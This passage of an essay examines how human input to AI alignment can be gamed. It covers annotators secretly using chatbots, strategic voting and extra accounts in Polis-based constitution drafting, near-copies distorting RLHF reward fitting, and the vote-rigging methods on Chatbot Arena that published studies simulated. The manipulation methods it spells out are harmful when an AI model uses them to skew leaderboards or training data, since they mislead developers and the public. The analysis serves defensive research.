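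where both averages cover everyone who might support the proposal. If a supporter's evidence is equally likely to show any benefit from 0 to 10 and a check costs 1, a plain vote has a weight of about 3.5, and people should make specific claims only if their evidence shows a benefit above 4.5. If a check costs 2, the weight rises to 4.3 and the threshold to 6.3. When checks are expensive, more people should simply vote.

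Erlanson and Kleiner build on a 2014 model by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, in which several people want the same indivisible item. The organiser names a favoured person in advance, and that person gets the item unless somebody else claims to value it above a threshold. In that case, it goes to whoever has the highest claim after subtracting the cost of checking. A developer with one place to fill on an expert panel could use a rule like this if it could verify the candidates' qualifications.

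Both models are purely theoretical. Neither uses money, so their logic applies directly to an unpaid process. But the penalty only works on people who care about the decision, and many hired annotators don't. Rejecting a good principle because one supporter lied would also punish everyone else who wanted it. In the models this never happens because nobody lies, but real contributors may misunderstand the rule or risk lying.

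A more basic limit is that Erlanson and Kleiner designed their mechanism for private information that rests on "hard facts". The organiser can check how many people the helpline would reach, but not how strongly the director feels about reaching them. Contributors who learn that only facts earn extra weight may present their values as facts.

### Answers written by AI

An annotator can now get a chatbot to do the work. The best direct evidence on how often this happens is Guntuku (2026), *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*. The study surveyed 2,500 workers on an online research platform, then matched ChatGPT histories donated by weekly users to those users' platform records, which covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies.

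Only 1% of the submissions involved AI assistance, with no detectable increase over more than three years. But 68% of the workers whose histories the study examined had used AI at least once, and 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because people who cheat heavily may be less willing to hand over their chat histories, and these records wouldn't show use of other chatbots. The platform also has a reputation for quality, so the rate may be higher among cheaper sources of annotation.

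Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers in language processing and related fields, and 44% reported seeing AI use in their crowdsourced data. This is compatible with the finding of a 1% rate of AI use in written answers. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of involving AI, a study with 100 answers would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such answer.

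The researchers in that survey most often relied on distinctive writing styles and unusually fast completion times to detect AI use. Writing style can't help when an annotator only clicks on the better of two responses. In Guntuku's data, half of the assisted submissions involved questions with a fixed range of answers, which the platform's AI detector didn't cover because it was designed for open-ended text.

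Checking answers for accuracy may not help either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 people in the United States to label texts from published studies, and compared their labels with those of language models and the original human coders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots. The models agreed with the original coders about as often as those coders agreed with one another, but the recruited workers agreed with the coders less often. An annotator who secretly used a model could therefore look more reliable than one who labeled the texts unaided.

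Golden questions have the same weakness, especially if a reward model selects them, because a chatbot will probably get a question right when its answer is nearly certain. A chatbot can also answer repeated questions consistently. An annotator who uses a chatbot may pass both tests more easily than a careful person with unusual opinions.

How much an AI-written answer matters depends on what the developer wanted from the annotator. If the annotator was meant to apply the developer's own standards, the answer may be accurate, although asking the model directly would have been cheaper. If the annotator was meant to represent a group of people, the answer is worthless even if it looks sensible, because it isn't the annotator's own judgment.

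At present, workers caught using AI seem unlikely to be penalized, which gives them little reason to obey a ban. Guntuku found that workers were almost always paid for AI-assisted submissions, even when the instructions prohibited AI, and that the platform's clients approved these submissions about as often as unassisted ones. Because a small group of workers accounts for most of the AI use, a developer could briefly check everyone's work and then investigate the few who look suspicious. It would still need better evidence than a fast completion time before excluding anyone, since some people work quickly.

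## Public input to a constitution when anyone can take part

An annotator answers questions the developer chose. When a developer asks the public to help write a constitution, contributors can also propose the principles everyone votes on. This gives them new ways to influence the result, such as steering the agenda towards their own concerns, submitting several near-copies of one idea, recruiting allies or opening extra accounts.

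People can sway an open consultation without giving a false answer. Strategyproofness is defined for a fixed list of options and a fixed number of ballots, so a strategyproof rule can still reward a campaign group that brings in 500 honest supporters. This is ordinary campaigning in an election, but in a consultation meant to represent the public, it gives the best-organised group the largest say.

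### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, asked a sample of Americans to write principles for a language model. As Huang, Liao and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the process had six steps:

1. PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 US adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They had to have read about generative AI and discussed it recently, because pilots without this requirement attracted more spam.
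2. The organisers posted 21 example statements on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. Participants had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, and reworded some others. This left 275.
4. The researchers ranked these by a consensus score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.
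5. They merged similar statements and rewrote the results as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". This produced 75 principles.
6. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical model on its existing constitution.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did about as well on language and mathematics. These results concern the quality of the principles and can't show whether people voted honestly.

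The sample size is slightly unclear. The paper gives 1,002 people, but its two opinion groups add up to 1,094, and its average of 34 votes per person fits the larger number better.

Huang and colleagues describe no payment that depended on anyone's answers. Participants still had a reason to care, because the organisers said in the instructions that they would use the rules directly to instruct a chatbot. The vote therefore had the kind of consequence that Carson and Groves consider necessary for honest answers.

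The organisers also shaped the agenda. Huang and colleagues doubt that their 21 example statements made a material difference, since the final list had 275 statements. But at least nine of the 21 reappear in the constitution, alone or merged with others. Participants might have proposed the same ideas without prompting, but the process had no comparison group to test this. Moderators also rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that the model couldn't do so.

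### The group-consensus score

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote. In this case it found two, with 708 and 386 members. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula for scoring a statement $s$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g(s)+1}{N_g(s)+2}$$

$N_g(s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on the statement, and $A_g(s)$ is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 set a group's estimated support at one half before anyone in it has voted. Because the formula multiplies the groups' support, a large group can't make up for a small group's opposition.

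Suppose a statement receives 88 votes from group A and 48 from group B, about as many as an average statement would have received in 2023:

| | Support in group A | Support in group B | Score | Above 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 81/90 = 0.90 | 42/50 = 0.84 | 0.756 | Yes |
| Two supporters in group B vote "disagree" | 0.90 | 40/50 = 0.80 | 0.720 | No |
| Two supporters in group A vote "disagree" | 79/90 = 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.737 | Yes |

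Two people in the smaller group can therefore block a statement that nearly 90% of voters support. They might do this even if they like the statement, because the constitution had room for only 95 ideas and blocking one makes space for another. Voting honestly is safest for someone who cares about just one statement, since agreeing with it never lowers its score unless the vote changes how Polis groups voters.

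Raising a statement's score is harder. Suppose group A's support is 0.90 and group B's is 35/50, for a score of 0.63. If 27 new accounts joined group B and all agreed with the statement, the score would pass 0.723. New accounts in group A could not achieve this, because even unanimous support there would raise the score only to 0.70. To be sorted into group B, the new accounts would have to vote like its members on other statements.

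Polis could also put a bloc in a group of its own. If ten opponents formed a third group and all disagreed with a statement, their votes would multiply its score by 1/12. The Computational Democracy Project presents this veto as protection against a "tyranny of the majority", but acknowledges that scores can vary significantly with how the software draws the groups.

Participants cast about 35 votes each, roughly an eighth of the 275 statements. If Polis showed statements at random, a bloc would need about 16 people for two of them, on average, to see a particular statement. But anyone could keep voting after reaching the minimum, so two determined people could have voted on almost every statement.

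Most of the protection in 2023 came from outside the formula:

| Threat | Safeguard | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Extra accounts | A survey company supplied the participants | Recruitment |
| Organised allies | The sample had to resemble the US population | Recruitment |
| Spam | Participants had to know about AI and vote before proposing | Recruitment and platform |
| Near-copies | Moderators deleted duplicates, and researchers merged similar statements | Moderation and editing |
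| A majority outvoting a minority | The score multiplied support across groups | Rule |
| A minority blocking popular statements | None | The rule makes this easier |

Huang and colleagues report no test for strategic voting. They found little polarisation. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by about 75 percentage points. But the rule removed the statements that divided people most, including one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty first. Few people had any reason to lie about the surviving principles, such as being friendly and truthful.

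### OpenAI's surveys

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English, and asked them to judge examples instead of voting on a list of principles. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts, with four possible responses to each. They ranked the responses, explained their choices, rated some criteria for a good response and could write their own. HyperAI's listing of the *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* reports 18,384 assessments of 1,078 prompts, about 17 per prompt.

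A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Where people disagreed with it, researchers and an AI model separately drafted changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

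The public's answers therefore reached the models only through a text that OpenAI's staff had the final say over. OpenAI didn't use a formula to decide which changes to make, and it acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants. It also chose the prompts, so a campaign group couldn't have forced a vote on its favourite subject. Contributors would have found it hard to see how a false ranking might help them, but they also had little assurance that a careful one would matter. The account doesn't mention paying for particular answers or testing for strategic ones.

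In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published *CoVal*, a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, which people had rated and written in this survey. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. Nobody else saw the criteria a participant wrote, which prevented campaigning for votes but meant that each new criterion had only its author's rating.

In the full version of the dataset, a response that meets a criterion earns

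$$\text{mean rating} \times \sqrt[4]{\text{number of raters}}$$

before an adjustment that puts all the prompts on the same scale. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it counts for 10. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average also counts for 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If the first person writes the same idea in three different ways, it could count for 30. A shorter version of the dataset reduces this problem by merging near-copies and keeping at most four criteria per prompt.

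With no limit on total points, people can also give every criterion they like a 10. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to examine how models behave and don't report training a model on the criteria. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The criteria therefore somewhat predict preferences, but the study didn't test whether people had exaggerated their ratings.

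Voting on separate sentences may also work less well for newer constitutions. *Claude's Constitution*, published the same month, has changed from a concise list to an extended explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. A sentence chosen by vote could contradict the reasoning around it.

### False identities

Both companies recruited their participants. On an open website, one person could register many times, and a voting rule can't easily stop the extra accounts from influencing the result.

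A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by casting more than one ballot. In 2008 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer worked out which rules have this property, treat all options alike, and never make anyone better off by staying away. These rules are hardly usable. Some of the time they may pick an option at random. Otherwise they draw two options by lot and choose the one that every voter prefers, or toss a coin between them if even one voter disagrees.

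A voting rule that gives no one a reason to open extra accounts has to ignore how many people are on each side. With 999 votes for A and one for B, it gives each option a 50% chance. If it favoured A, a single supporter of A facing a single supporter of B could gain by opening 998 more accounts.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) studies voting rules that don't use chance. It proves that a rule with both properties in its title must treat all voters alike, but can't also treat all options alike if voters may rank them in any order. With two options, this is because a rule that treats voters and options alike has no way to choose when one person votes for A and one for B.

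An organiser can keep people from gaining influence through extra accounts by favouring a default. For example, a process could adopt a new principle only if nobody objects, but one objector could then block every proposal.

Random dictatorship is strategyproof but not false-name-proof. If one of 1,000 contributors opens 99 extra accounts, their chance of being drawn rises from 0.1% to 9.1%. Quadratic voting is also vulnerable. Ten accounts with 100 credits each could together put 100 votes on one issue, while a single account would need 10,000 credits to do the same.

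Extra accounts can also move the median. In the earlier refusal example, with ideal points of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the contributor at 9 can raise the median from 5 to 9 by opening four extra accounts. The effect is smaller in a larger crowd. Someone who casts 100 ballots at the top of the scale, alongside 999 other people, moves the result from the middle opinion to about the 55th percentile.

On a single scale, a default can again ensure that nobody gains from extra accounts. The rule keeps the default unless every ballot lies on the same side of it, in which case it chooses the ballot nearest the default. With a default of 3, the five contributors would get 3, because one of them wants 2. With a default of 1, they would get 2. However, this rule lets one person near the default stop a thousand others from moving the result further. An organiser who wants the result to depend on how many people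 hold each view therefore has to check that each account belongs to a different person.

### Near-copies

Copies can change a result even when nobody votes twice, because ordinary RLHF, like the Borda count, ranks responses by average win rate. Suppose people compare three responses, and then someone adds a near-copy of C:

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Average after copying C |
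|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | – | 60% | 50% | 55% | 53.3% |
| Response B | 40% | – | 65% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Response C | 50% | 35% | – | 42.5% | 45% |

A wins at first. After the addition, B wins, because it now gets credit for beating C twice. A supporter of B therefore benefits from copying a weak rival, although nobody's preferences have changed. (The last column assumes that people choose between C and its copy at random.)

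Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method of fitting a reward model has this weakness. They want a method in which adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes any response's score. To achieve this, they weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data, so a response and its near-copy roughly split one weight between them. With these weights, A would stay ahead in the table.

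In one example, a response starts with a weight of 0.375. After someone adds a near-copy, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, while the weights of the other two responses fall from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. But the method might create a new opportunity for manipulation. A response unlike all the others gets a large weight, so people may gain by submitting unusual responses.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method scored romance highest on the original data but art highest after the researchers added near-copies, while the weighted method's scores hardly changed. The researchers caution that the example doesn't show how common near-copies are in real training data. Their proof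 also assumes that the developer has enough comparisons between every pair of responses, which is rarely true when a model writes new responses for each comparison.

Random dictatorship handles copies well. If 30% of ballots name one principle and somebody adds a near-copy, those ballots may split between the two, but the chance of drawing a ballot for one of them remains 30%. A median also avoids the problem because people report a point on a scale, so there is no list of proposals to copy, although whoever chooses the scales still controls the agenda.

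A constitution can include many winning statements, so duplicates could give one idea extra weight in training. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements to avoid this. They also counted distinct ideas, which kept duplicates from taking up places on the list. Even so, at least five of the final 75 principles require truth or factual accuracy in slightly different words.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

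The best-studied open system is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes using the Bradley-Terry model. It doesn't pay people to vote a particular way, but a high rank brings publicity and customers to a model's developer, so some people have a motive to cheat.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities identified with more than 95% accuracy which model had written a response. They then simulated an attacker who votes only when a chosen model appears. Moving the second-placed model to first took about 700 votes, which required about 45,000 visits because the chosen model rarely appears. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100 votes and 206,000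 visits.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient way to manipulate the ranking. Because the models' scores are calculated together, a false vote between two rivals can help a third model. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Raising one model 15 places took many more.

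*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) extends this to prompts and copies of models, using more than 100,000 stored votes on 55 models. Strategic votes raised some models by up to 20 places. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen rival raised one model from 19th to fourth, by the same logic as copying C in the table. An attacker could also write prompts in a language that the favoured model handles unusually well, and then vote honestly. Combining the methods raised a model by up to 45 places.

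Fleisig and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the same link with the Borda count. Even a fairly run leaderboard would have them, and so would a public consultation that pooled comparisons the same way.

All three studies simulated attacks using past votes, so they show how much damage cheating could do but not how often it happens. In a note in the first study, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. That study's researchers had told the site about the problem in August 2024, and Min and colleagues contacted it separately that September. The site already limited how quickly people could vote, blocked bots, looked for malicious users and discarded votes when a response revealed the model's name. After working with the first team, it began adding logins and another bot test.

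These measures make false votes harder to cast, but a false vote has the same effect once the site accepts it. An attacker on Chatbot Arena also has to work out which models wrote the responses, whereas someone who wants to defeat a proposed principle only has to read it to know how to vote.
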